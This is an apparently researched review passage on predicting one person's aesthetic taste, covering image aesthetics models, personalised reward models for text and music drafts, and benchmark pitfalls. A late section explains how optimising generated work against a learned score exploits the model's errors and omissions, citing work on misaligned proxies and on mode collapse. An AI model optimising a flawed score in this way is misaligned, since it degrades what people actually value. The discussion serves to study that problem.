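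The comparison with HPSv3 was also uneven, since PAMELA had trained on this collection and HPSv3 had not, which could account for part of the 2-point gain. But when Maerten and colleagues removed the information about the viewer and predicted average ratings, the two models did almost equally well, so the training data probably didn't help PAMELA much. With only 27 new viewers, another sample might give a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

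There is some direct evidence that the personal part is real. Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA to improve prompts for six viewers from its training data, and collected 7,650 choices between the resulting images. Their scores imply that a viewer would prefer an image made for them to one made for somebody else about 54% of the time, and would prefer one made for somebody else to the original about 53% of the time. So roughly half of the improvement came from knowing the viewer, and the rest from making images that people liked in general.

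A model might learn more from 15 ratings if it chose the images carefully. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, pick images that are likely to divide people. Their system predicts how the public would rate an image on five levels and measures the spread. If everyone would call an image fair, the spread is 0 and a viewer's rating reveals little about their taste. If half would give it the highest level and half the lowest, the spread is 2, the largest possible. The system also favours images on which it expects the viewer to differ from the public. It then borrows from the models of viewers with similar taste. It predicted personal ratings better than earlier methods on four collections of photographs. An assistant could choose drafts for a songwriter this way, although a draft that divides the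 public over its lyrics may reveal nothing about the songwriter's taste in harmony.

### How the same image gains or loses value

The models described so far treat each person's taste as fixed. *A computational model of aesthetic value* (Brielmann and Dayan, 2021) instead treats liking as a by-product of learning to perceive the world. In this model, people enjoy things they can process easily and things that prepare them for what they expect to see later. Both kinds of enjoyment depend on what a person has already seen.

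In the simplest case, pictures differ in a single feature, such as how dense their marks are. The viewer has adapted to an average density μ and now sees a picture with density s. With constants left out, the ease of processing is

r = −(s − μ)² / 2

which is highest when the picture matches what the viewer is used to. Looking at the picture moves the average towards it, by a fraction α of the difference:

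new μ = μ + α(s − μ)

If the viewer expects an average density of p in the long run, the value of what they learned is the amount by which they have become better prepared for it:

ΔV = [(p − μ)² − (p − new μ)²] / 2

Liking is then r + wΔV, where w is the weight the viewer gives to learning. Suppose the viewer is used to a density of 0, the picture has a density of 2, they expect to see many more like it (p = 2), and α is 0.5.

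| Viewing | μ before | r | ΔV | Liking if w = 1 | Liking if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| Third | 1.5 | −0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

With repeated viewing, one viewer comes to like the picture more while the other gets bored. The picture becomes easier to process each time, which pleases both of them, but it also leaves less to learn, which the second viewer minds more. If the viewers had expected to see pictures with a density of 0 in future, ΔV at the first viewing would have been −0.5, because adapting to this picture would have left them less prepared for those.

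Brielmann and Dayan fitted a simple version of the model to average beauty ratings of patterns before and after people had seen many similar ones. In a later test, 59 people rated pictures of dogs, and the model's estimates had a median correlation of 0.65 with individuals' ratings, compared with 0.01 for the average ratings of other people. The model also explained the ratings better when it received the pictures in the order people actually saw them. This supports the idea that earlier pictures affect the liking of later ones, though morphed photographs of dogs are very different from a songwriter's drafts. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* points out that the model does not cover mainly non-sensory pleasures, such as plot and character, and a songwriter may care as much about the words as the sound.

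The model holds p constant, which is reasonable for a viewer who has little control over what they will come across. But a songwriter who decides to spend the next year writing dense music changes p, and with it the value of every dense draft, before hearing anything new.

Reinforcement learning, in which experience of reward adjusts later predictions of it, offers a different explanation. Aleem, Correa-Herran and Grzywacz (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values*, propose that the aesthetic value of a thing is the reward that a person has learned to expect from things like it. With a single feature of strength u, the value is

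v = m × w × u

where w is now the weight that the person has learned for the feature and m, between 0 and 1, is their motivation at the time. When a reward r* arrives, the weight changes in proportion to the surprise:

new w = w + εm(r* − wu)u

Suppose u is 1, w is 0.2 and the learning rate ε is 0.5. A fully motivated person (m = 1) values the picture at 0.2. If friends admire it and the reward is 0.8, the weight rises to 0.5, and to 0.65 after a second such occasion. If the friends then lose interest and the reward drops to 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.38, even though the picture and the person's description of it are unchanged. With a motivation of 0.2, the first reward would have raised the weight only to 0.26. People who rarely engage with a kind of art should therefore be slow to acquire a taste for it.

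Because the weight belongs to the feature, praise for one picture also raises the value of other pictures with that feature. In simulations, Aleem and colleagues found that differences in motivation and social reward were enough to produce different tastes in different people and cultures. Grzywacz compared 16 versions of the model in *Stochasticity, Nonlinear Value Functions, and Update Rules in Learning Aesthetic Biases* (2021) and found that versions with curved relationships between features and value learned better when the rewards were curved too. He also notes that many sets of weights give the same value, as they did for the songwriter's slow, sparse drafts. These simulations show how taste could develop, but not how well the equations fit any real person.

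Each theory provides a candidate for f, the function that turns a songwriter's present standard into the next one. The standard changes through exposure in one theory and through reward in the other, and songwriters get plenty of both. Neither theory has a term for the act of making something, so if making changes taste in some further way, as some philosophers think, neither would account for that change.

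### Choosers and makers

*Predicting A Creator's Preferences In, and From, Interactive Generative Art* (Parikh, 2020) came closer to a maker's situation. It used Strokes, a tool that draws overlapping coloured shapes. A user chooses the palette, the number of lines, their thickness and whether they are curved, and the software places the shapes at random. Despite the paper's title, the 311 participants chose between pairs of images from the tool rather than making their own. They compared a default setting with eight alternatives, and did this three times with different random layouts. They also answered 12 questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred wine or beer, whether they preferred country or rock music, and whether they were introverts.

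People were fairly consistent. Parikh could predict their third choice from the first two 81% of the time, compared with 62% for always predicting the default. A simple classifier trained on 310 participants predicted each of the remaining participant's preferences within the tool from their others. It was right 64% of the time, on a scoring method where always guessing the more common answer gives 50%. Some of this accuracy was trivial, because people who like thick lines tend to like the thickest ones, but it fell only to 62% when Parikh removed such overlaps. Preferences in other areas of life predicted choices in the tool no better than chance, and vice versa.

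Taste may carry over better between similar tasks. *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior* reports that models fitted to a person's ratings of faces predicted their ratings of art with an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.55 for models fitted to their ratings of other art. Knowing which pictures of one kind a person likes apparently helps predict which of another kind they will like, while knowing that they prefer dark chocolate is little help in predicting the line thickness they prefer. A songwriter's playlists might therefore help an assistant more than their general profile would, though ratings of pictures can't establish that.

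Nearly all the data in this field come from viewers. An exception is *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning* (2020), which applies neural networks to an artist's exploration of the images a generative system can produce. The paper notes that an image may suit the artist because it fits their idea of high aesthetic value, or because it belongs to a category that matters to the exploration. A songwriter might likewise keep an ugly draft because it suggests where to go next, and a model trained to predict liking would wrongly count the draft as one they liked.

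Brachmann and Redies describe Philip Galanter's argument that artists evaluate at three stages. They judge other people's work while learning, make many small judgements while producing their own, and learn something new from a last look at the finished piece. Ratings of paintings and generated images resemble the judgements of the first stage. An assistant would instead have to predict the small judgements of the second stage, which hardly anyone has collected.

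The ceiling on prediction would also be harder to estimate for makers, because their standards may change between two ratings of the same draft. Asking for some ratings twice within a few days, as in the test with the March drafts, would help separate these changes from noise.

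## Personalised reward models and the part of taste that resists description

A personalised reward model has to predict one person's choices from very few examples. A language model that scores text may have billions of adjustable weights. A chatbot user may have compared only a few dozen answers, and even the songwriter has judged only 200 drafts. Developers therefore train most of the model on many people's choices and fit only a small part to the individual, and that part limits whose taste the model can represent.

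### Three ways to fit a model to one person

Matrix factorisation can't place a film nobody has rated. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt it to text that nobody has seen before. A network reads any draft and produces several component scores, which are the same whoever is judging. Each user has a weight for every component, and the user's reward for a draft is the weighted sum:

r = w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + …

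Researchers call this a low-rank model because it uses a few components instead of a separate reward function for every user. Each user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Bose and colleagues train the components and weights together on many people's comparisons. For a new user, they keep the components fixed and fit only the weights, so a handful of comparisons may be enough.

Suppose there are two components, which score three drafts as follows. The last three columns give the total reward under different pairs of weights.

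| Draft | R₁ | R₂ | Weights 0.75, 0.25 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ballad | 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Stadium anthem | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Spoken-word piece | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

If a new songwriter keeps the ballad over the anthem 82% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 1.5 between their scores. With a weight of w on the first component and 1 − w on the second, the gap is 3w − 3(1 − w), so w is 0.75. The model can then use this weight to score any draft for the songwriter, including drafts in styles they have never judged.

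Another songwriter always keeps the spoken-word piece over either of the others. That piece scores 1 whatever the weights, while the better of the ballad and the anthem always scores at least 1.5, so no permitted weights rank it first. The best fit is a weight of 0.5 on each component. Even then, the model gives only a 38% probability to choices the songwriter makes every time, and more comparisons of the same kind won't improve the fit.

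The span of the components is the set of reward functions that some choice of weights can produce, but LoRe can produce only the mixtures within it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights and splits each user's weights into a population part and a personal deviation. If the population weights are 1 and 0.5 and this songwriter's deviations are −2 and −1.5, the totals are −1 and −1. The spoken-word piece then ranks first because it has the least of what the songwriter dislikes.

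Negative weights let the model represent more people, but they don't add components. If no component captures the way a voice drags behind the beat, two pieces that differ only in that get the same score whatever the weights, even for a songwriter who loves it. Training creates components that help predict earlier users' choices, so it's unlikely to create one for a feature none of them cared about.

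Shared components do help with the problem of the extra singers. Even if the songwriter's 200 drafts all have one singer, other users may have judged songs with three, and the component scores will reflect their choices. The model then predicts how much the songwriter likes harmony from the songwriter's weights on everything else. This is better than setting the unknown weight to zero, but the prediction depends on the songwriter's tastes being correlated in the same way as other people's.

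The span also limits which changes in taste a model can track. A songwriter who tires of ballads and turns to anthems moves from weights of 0.75 on ballads and 0.25 on anthems towards 0.25 and 0.75. A model could follow this change by refitting the weights to recent choices, much as PrefGen does with its short windows. If the songwriter turned to something outside the span, even frequent refitting would not be enough.

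A latent-variable model is more flexible. Bose and colleagues describe variational preference learning, in which one network turns a user's comparisons into a code, a list of numbers with no set meaning. A second network uses the code to score a draft. The score need not be a sum of components, so a code could represent someone who likes harmony in slow songs and hates it in fast ones. Training adds noise to the codes, which makes the second network more likely to give sensible scores for new users as well as earlier ones. But the second network learned what the codes mean from those earlier users, and it will still produce a score for someone quite unlike them, even though no data support it.

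A prompt-based model describes the user in words. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) give a language model pairs of chatbot answers and ask it to guess which one a user preferred and why. They discard the explanations that led to wrong guesses and keep the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The language model then uses this set to write a persona, a short description of what the user seems to want. The final prompt contains the persona and a few of the user's past choices. A description could in principle mention anything that language can express, including a voice that drags behind the beat, so it has no fixed list of components. But the method only works if the language model can notice the feature in the drafts and someone can put the taste into words.

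### How much does knowing the person help?

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe correctly picked the answer a new user preferred 71% of the time on PRISM, compared with 61% for a model without personalisation. PRISM is a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the answers. The 71% is unreliable because, as Eldagla and colleagues found, the published software formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, adding brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise them without learning anything about the user. When they corrected the fault, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model that LoRe starts from. They report confirming in private correspondence with Bose and colleagues that the fault had affected the published figures.

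Eldagla and colleagues then tested their method on Community Alignment, another collection of choices between chatbot answers, using 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The method beat the general reward model by 3 percentage points. But setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the population weights. The personal deviations did not help even people with more than 200 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights never beat using the population weights, and was about 1 point worse when each user had five comparisons.

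The method can find personal preferences if they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues removed the existing preference along one direction from the PRISM data and inserted an artificial one, which half the users liked and the other half disliked. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real data may contain personal preferences that are weaker, or that a weighted sum can't express. People may also mostly want the same things from a chatbot's answer, such as accuracy, and differ more about songs. The private part of taste was much larger for abstract paintings than for faces, so results from chatbots may understate what personalisation could do for creative work.

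Ryan and colleagues tried to make the test more personal by keeping only comparisons on which several language models disagreed. They took these from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The largest model they tested in full had 70 billion weights and gave the following accuracies:

| What the prompt contained about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
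|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The past choices helped, but the persona did not, either alone or added to the choices. The choices may have contained something the persona missed. But the margins of error were about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 point for PRISM, and a smaller model did benefit from personas on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted. A language model judged that the largest model's personas matched the right user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's statement 46% or 47% of the time. Much of the personas' content would evidently have suited almost anyone.

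An ordinary reward model that ignored the user but was trained on many other people's choices from the same two sources reached 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas raised these figures by less than a point. The latent-variable model, which Ryan and colleagues tested only at smaller sizes, reached about 58% on PRISM, while ordinary reward models of the same sizes reached 62% and 64%. This suggests that when data are scarce, learning more about people in general can help more than learning a little about one person. It does not show that user codes are useless, because the ordinary models had much more training data. PAMELA's gain on images was also small, at two points.

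*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence of general quality by having a language model write both answers to each question. It used 2,830 questions from different people, each with a written list of what that person needed from an answer. One answer met these needs and the other deliberately did not. The best reward model picked the answer that met the person's needs 72.4% of the time for arts and entertainment questions and 75.9% of the time for lifestyle questions.

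The best scorer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, achieved its result without any information about the person who had asked. Human raters had scored the answers that met the person's needs about half a point higher for general helpfulness, on a five-point scale, so a model could often choose correctly by picking the more helpful answer. Gemini had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage. When Ma and colleagues gave it the list of needs, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Adding the person's past questions to the prompt generally made reward models less accurate, but using a separate model trained to turn those questions into a list of likely needs recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original scores.

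This benchmark tests whether a model can work out what someone would have written down. By design, it excludes any preference the person could not have described. It also contains no departures by a maker, since each person asked a single question and a machine wrote both answers.

### Sixty readers of short passages

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied creative writing directly. The researchers paid 60 people to read 100 pairs of passages and choose the one they preferred in each, or say they were unsure. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, workshop stories and an online writing forum. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, a language model had written one of the passages.

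Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with an average agreement score of 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If nobody had been unsure and each passage had been equally likely to win, that score would mean two readers chose the same passage about 57% of the time. But most readers shared one preference, since only six of the 60 chose human-written passages over machine-written ones more often than the reverse.

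Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices and tested it on the remaining ten, repeating this until every choice had been tested. The best individual models were right 75.8% of the time, while models trained on the majority's choices predicted those choices 67.7% of the time. With only 15 training examples, the individual models still reached about 70%. These figures are probably too high, though they look much better than the results for chatbots.

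The problem is how Chung and colleagues decided when to stop training. They ran ten passes over a reader's choices, tested the model after each pass, and kept the best test result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 65%. On ten pairs, its score will vary by about 15 percentage points from chance alone. Taking the better of two independent scores would add about 8 points on average. Ten passes of the same training run are far from independent, so we can't calculate the true inflation, but it could be several points. The methods that had no stopping point to choose did worse:

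| Method for predicting one reader's choices | Accuracy | Stopping point chosen on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 75.8% | Yes |
| Small neural network | 71.2% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | 62.4% | No |
| Written profile of the reader | 61.4% | No |

The top two methods are also more flexible, which may account for some of their lead. But the same problem affects the comparison between individual and majority taste. Each test of a majority model used about 200 pairs, so its score varied by only about 3 points, and picking the best result would have added much less than it did for the individual models. The smaller tests could explain some or even all of the individual models' 8-point advantage. The figure of 70% from 15 examples has the same weakness, so it is an optimistic estimate for an assistant with 15 verdicts from a songwriter.

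A language model that had seen none of the readers' choices predicted the majority choice about as well as the trained model did. General models already seem to capture much of people's shared taste in prose, so a songwriter's own verdicts are most useful for showing where the songwriter's taste differs.

### What people say they like

Before reading any passages, the 60 participants answered questions about how much and why they read, which genres they enjoyed, and which qualities they valued, such as rich characters or surprising plots. These answers are stated preferences, and the participants' choices between passages are revealed preferences. If the two matched closely, an assistant could replace many comparisons with a short questionnaire.

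Readers' survey answers did not closely match their choices. When Chung and colleagues trained one language model on everyone's choices and survey answers, it was right about 54% of the time on new pairs from readers it had been trained on and 52% for new readers. The best method used the survey to adjust a simple model of each reader and reached 63% for new readers. But the adjustment was only a small correction to weights that were the same for everyone, so shared taste may explain most of that accuracy. The survey answers were still somewhat informative. In one group, all nine readers said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices did lean towards suspense. But knowing that someone likes thrillers does little to predict which of two 150-word passages they will choose, particularly if neither comes from a thriller.

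In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for the reason in the PRISM data. Before their conversations, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including creativity, factual accuracy and helpfulness. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Chen and colleagues' measures of each quality included a text feature designed to stand for it, such as a count of particular words, and other participants' ratings of that quality in answers from the same language model.

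People who said a quality mattered to them favoured answers from models that others saw as strong in it, but not answers that scored higher on the text feature designed to measure it. So their statements reflected what they perceived in an answer, but not the measurable features behind that perception. A songwriter who asks for something "raw" may be describing their taste accurately, and a system that translates the word into distortion and a fast tempo may still get it wrong.

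More specific remarks were easier to use. Length counted for less in the ratings of people whose written feedback had asked for brevity, even when that feedback came from an earlier conversation, and for more in the ratings of people who had wanted longer answers. People's general priorities did not predict this. An assistant may therefore learn more from "the intro is too long" than from a statement that the songwriter values economy.

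Chen and colleagues also found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to features such as length. Yet personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences improved them by 1.11 points. The median person had only six conversations, so the estimates of individual weights were too uncertain to help much. People may therefore still have real and stable private tastes, even though personalisation gained little. Chen and colleagues describe a follow-up with 530 returning PRISM participants two years later, in which training on a person's own choices again did only marginally better than training on everyone's.

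Shared components may also suit some kinds of people better than others. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) modelled 101 readers of short fiction using 17 features of the text and found two broad profiles. One group, mainly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mainly experts, cared more about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and how emotion changed over the story. The experts and lay readers mostly judged different collections of stories, which may account for some of the difference. If the difference in taste is real, a model trained mostly on casual listeners could lack the components that a professional songwriter uses to judge a draft.

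### The articulability gap

Many developers now train language models with written criteria that another language model applies, or with programs that check answers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these methods miss. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, divided into 42 prediction tasks. The texts include stories, jokes, news, academic papers, patents, mathematical answers and computer code. The judgements are votes, acceptances, prizes and similar decisions that people had already made, none of them for the research.

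Spangher and colleagues compared three kinds of predictor for each task. The simplest used only programs, which can check whether code runs or how a story's paragraphs are arranged. The second added written criteria, such as whether a story's prose reads smoothly aloud or keeps up small tensions. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, with or without the criteria's scores. The articulability gap is how much better a model trained directly on judgements predicts preference than the best written criteria do.

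The written criteria predicted upvotes on the story forum r/WritingPrompts much less accurately than the full model did. Spangher and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. The written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore achieved about 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 out of 0.292).

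Some of the full model's advantage came from cues unrelated to quality, such as signs of when someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues estimated that the model would score about 0.73 without them. If the criteria still scored 0.665, they would account for about 72% of the predictable preference, and the gap would be about half as large. The size of the remaining gap depends a lot on which cues one counts as irrelevant.

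It could also be that nobody had found the right criteria yet. Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods to search for them, and going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665. To estimate what further searching would add, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen animals. If G is the improvement from the latest round of searching and μ is the share of its proposals that were new, the estimated value of everything still undiscovered is

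G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the latest round raised the score by 0.003 and a quarter of its proposals were new, the estimated gain from further rounds is 0.003 × 0.25/0.75, or 0.001. For story upvotes, the score for written criteria levelled off at about 0.668. The estimate assumes that searches find the more useful criteria first. A rare but powerful criterion could violate that assumption, but it would close the gap only if it accounted for nearly all of it.

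Combining the existing criteria in more complicated ways did not help either. When Spangher and colleagues added the part of the full model's score that the criteria couldn't reproduce to the criteria's prediction, that prediction's score rose from 0.665 to 0.773. The full model had therefore learned something about the stories that the criteria missed. Among stories written for the same prompt, it also picked one that readers favoured about 6 percentage points more often than the criteria did.

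This still doesn't prove that the missing part can't be described. "Articulable" here means that a particular language model can apply the description, and a better model might extract more from the same words. On the forum r/Jokes, written criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85% of the predictable preference, although many people would expect humour to be especially hard to explain.

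### Novelty, surprise and best-of lists

To find out what the criteria missed, Spangher and colleagues had two annotators compare texts with large and small gaps. Of the texts with large gaps, about a third stood out for clear writing, about a quarter for a twist or a wider perspective at the end, and about a sixth for novelty. The annotators could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. The part of taste that resists description therefore seems to include plain clarity as well as novelty and surprise.

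Novelty is hard to judge from one text because it depends on what other people have already written. A language model given only a story and a list of criteria may lack information about which ideas are common on the forum. The full model was trained on the forum's stories, so it may have learned which ideas are stale. Human readers learn this in a similar way, by spending time in the community.

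But something new to the community may not be a departure, which is something new for the maker. A forum writer known for twist endings might please readers with another twist that is new to the forum but routine for the writer. A quiet domestic scene by the same writer could be a major departure but look like hundreds of other posts. CreativePreferences probably contains many stories in which writers broke with their earlier work, but its labels show how readers received those stories, not whether the writers thought the change was right.

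The articulability gap also depended on who was judging. Community votes generally had the largest gaps and expert selections the smallest. For academic papers, written criteria accounted for 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). For fiction, best-of lists chosen by editors had no gap.

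One explanation is that editors have to justify their choices and so rely on reasons they can state, while a large crowd can share habits of taste that nobody has written down. Another explanation is that the full model learned little about the editors' choices beyond what the criteria already covered. Expert selections were often among the hardest to predict, and the gap measures only what a trained model can pick up. If an editor recognises something that neither the criteria nor the model can detect, it adds nothing to the gap, even though the editor may be unable to explain the choice. So the result for best-of lists doesn't show that a written brief could replace an editor, let alone a songwriter's own ear.

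### Personal taste in the noise term

CreativePreferences measures shared preference. In its basic equation, a preference is the sum of a part that programs can check, a part that written criteria can describe, a part that only direct training captures, and a last term for noise and personal preference. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer one story and 40 prefer another. The full model learns that the first story is more likely to win. The other 40 readers' reasons for disagreeing go into the last term, even if each of them would make the same choice every time.

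The songwriter's private taste would go there too. The gap of 28% to 43% for story upvotes therefore doesn't measure how much of one person's taste resists description. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the best written description of a person's taste with a model trained directly on that person's choices, on the same test pairs.

LiteraryTaste comes close to this. The written profiles, which a language model derived from 90 of a reader's choices, predicted 61.4% of new choices. This suggests a personal gap of 14 points when compared with the fine-tuned model's 75.8%, but only 1 point when compared with logistic regression's 62.4%. The 75.8% is probably inflated, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The language models that wrote and applied the profiles date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might write better descriptions. Ryan and colleagues found that, with the largest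 model they tested, past choices were more useful than personas. This also points to a personal gap, but the people in their tests were judging chatbot answers.

### A test that contains departures

The people in these experiments were readers, voters, editors and chatbot users who judged what somebody else had written, usually over a short period. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts but rated language models' answers. The LiteraryTaste readers finished in two to five hours, so their taste had little time to change. Ryan and colleagues noted in 2025 that academic researchers had no large dataset of real people returning over hundreds of conversations, and called for one in which preferences could develop over time.

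Even with the right people, a common way of testing would hide the problem. Suppose a songwriter judges 100 drafts and changes direction after the 80th. If researchers set aside ten verdicts at random for testing, the training data will contain about 18 of the 20 verdicts made after the change, so the model will already have examples of the new direction. If they train on the first 80 verdicts and test on the last 20, the model will have to predict the new verdicts without any such examples, as an assistant would have to.

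An average over all verdicts could also hide the problem. Suppose one verdict in ten is a departure, and a model is right about 75% of the ordinary verdicts but only 30% of the departures. It can do worse than guessing on departures because it keeps predicting the old pattern. Its overall accuracy is still 70.5%, which would look respectable beside the results for readers. A useful test would keep each maker's verdicts in order and report accuracy on departures separately. It would also need many makers, because 20 verdicts from one songwriter might include only two departures.

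## What happens when work is optimised for a learned taste

Researchers usually test a taste model by comparing its scores for existing drafts with a person's choices. An assistant that uses best-of-N sampling to help a songwriter instead generates many new drafts and picks the one the model scores highest. That draft may have scored highest because the songwriter would love it or because the model overrated it, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A model that predicts choices among existing drafts well can therefore be a poor guide to what to write.

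### How selection favours the model's errors

Suppose the songwriter's liking for the assistant's drafts has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model scores each draft as that liking plus a random error with the same average and spread. This model would have a pairwise accuracy of 75%, close to the best figure for individual readers of short passages. If the assistant writes 100 drafts, the top score will average about 3.5, but the songwriter's liking for that draft will average only about 1.8. Selection still helps, because a random draft would average 0 and even a perfect model's pick would average only 2.5. But the score overstates the songwriter's liking by about 1.8 points, and with 10,000 drafts it would overstate it by about 2.7.

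The problem gets worse when the model is less reliable about some drafts than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 drafts are in familiar styles, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are unprecedented, and its errors on those have a standard deviation of 3. How much the songwriter likes the drafts varies equally in both groups.

| Group | Average score of the group's top draft | Songwriter's average liking for it |
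|---|---|---|
| 90 familiar drafts | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 unprecedented drafts | 4.9 | 0.5 |

An unprecedented draft will usually score highest, although the songwriter would usually prefer the best familiar one. A developer who knew the size of the errors could multiply the familiar scores by 0.8 and the unprecedented ones by 0.1, which would rank the familiar draft first again. But the songwriter's 200 verdicts contain no information about the model's errors on songs unlike any of the 200. Some models make the opposite error. They give unseen features a weight of zero, as in the case of the extra singers, so new features don't affect a draft's score and the assistant keeps writing ballads.

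### When the score leaves something out

Random errors in a score cancel out over many drafts if nobody selects for them, but an omission doesn't, because it affects every draft's score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who values several attributes of the world and an optimiser whose score covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, the optimiser can keep raising its score by taking them from the attributes the score omits.

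The paper's example is a content recommender, but the same arithmetic applies to a song. Suppose the songwriter values catchiness, polish, intimacy and strangeness equally, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The model has learned only about catchiness and polish.

| Catchiness and polish, each | Intimacy and strangeness, each | Model's score | Value to the songwriter |
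|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the score helps at first, because the early drafts are rough and forgettable. After the second row, each gain in catchiness and polish does more harm than good.

The loss in this table is modest because intimacy and strangeness can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. The first is that any large enough change to the world leads to something impossible or unwanted, which tends to hold when putting more resources into an attribute brings less and less benefit. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. When both hold, every fixed score that omits an attribute eventually causes such a loss.

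Picking the best of 100 drafts is far from optimising without limit, and some qualities of a song may not compete with each other. The theorem is more worrying for an assistant that keeps training its generator on the same score for months. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can gain if the optimiser doesn't change the attributes the score omits, or if the person revises the score often enough. They assume that the person's values don't change.

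### Why preference training narrows output

After preference training, language models tend to give the same few kinds of answer, which researchers call mode collapse. Even a flawless reward model would cause some narrowing, because training multiplies a draft's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the draft's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. A draft with a slightly higher reward than another can therefore become much more common.

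*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to the annotators who provide the preference data. They systematically favour familiar text, and the paper reports this bias in existing preference datasets.

A slight bias in people's ratings can have a large effect on what a generator writes. Suppose a generator writes ballads 50% of the time, waltzes 30% and spoken-word pieces 20%. People like all three equally, but when they rate drafts, familiarity adds half the natural logarithm of a draft's original probability to its reward. They then choose a ballad over a waltz 56% of the time and over a spoken-word piece 61% of the time. If β is 0.1, training raises each original probability to the sixth power and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The generator now writes ballads 95% of the time, waltzes 4% and spoken-word pieces less than 1%. A songwriter who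 rates drafts may well have the same bias towards familiar songs, and a model trained only on their ratings would then learn it too.

The missing alternatives may still be in the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts calling for an even spread of answers, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. According to the title, though, these models can describe the distribution they fail to produce. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model to write out possible answers with their probabilities. The method needs no retraining, but in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 93% with the plain request and 78%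 with the original version of Verbalized Sampling. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead builds variety into training, using explicit markers for different kinds of answer.

### Different models, similar answers

A songwriter who gets tired of one assistant's ideas may get much the same ideas from another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning essentially identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

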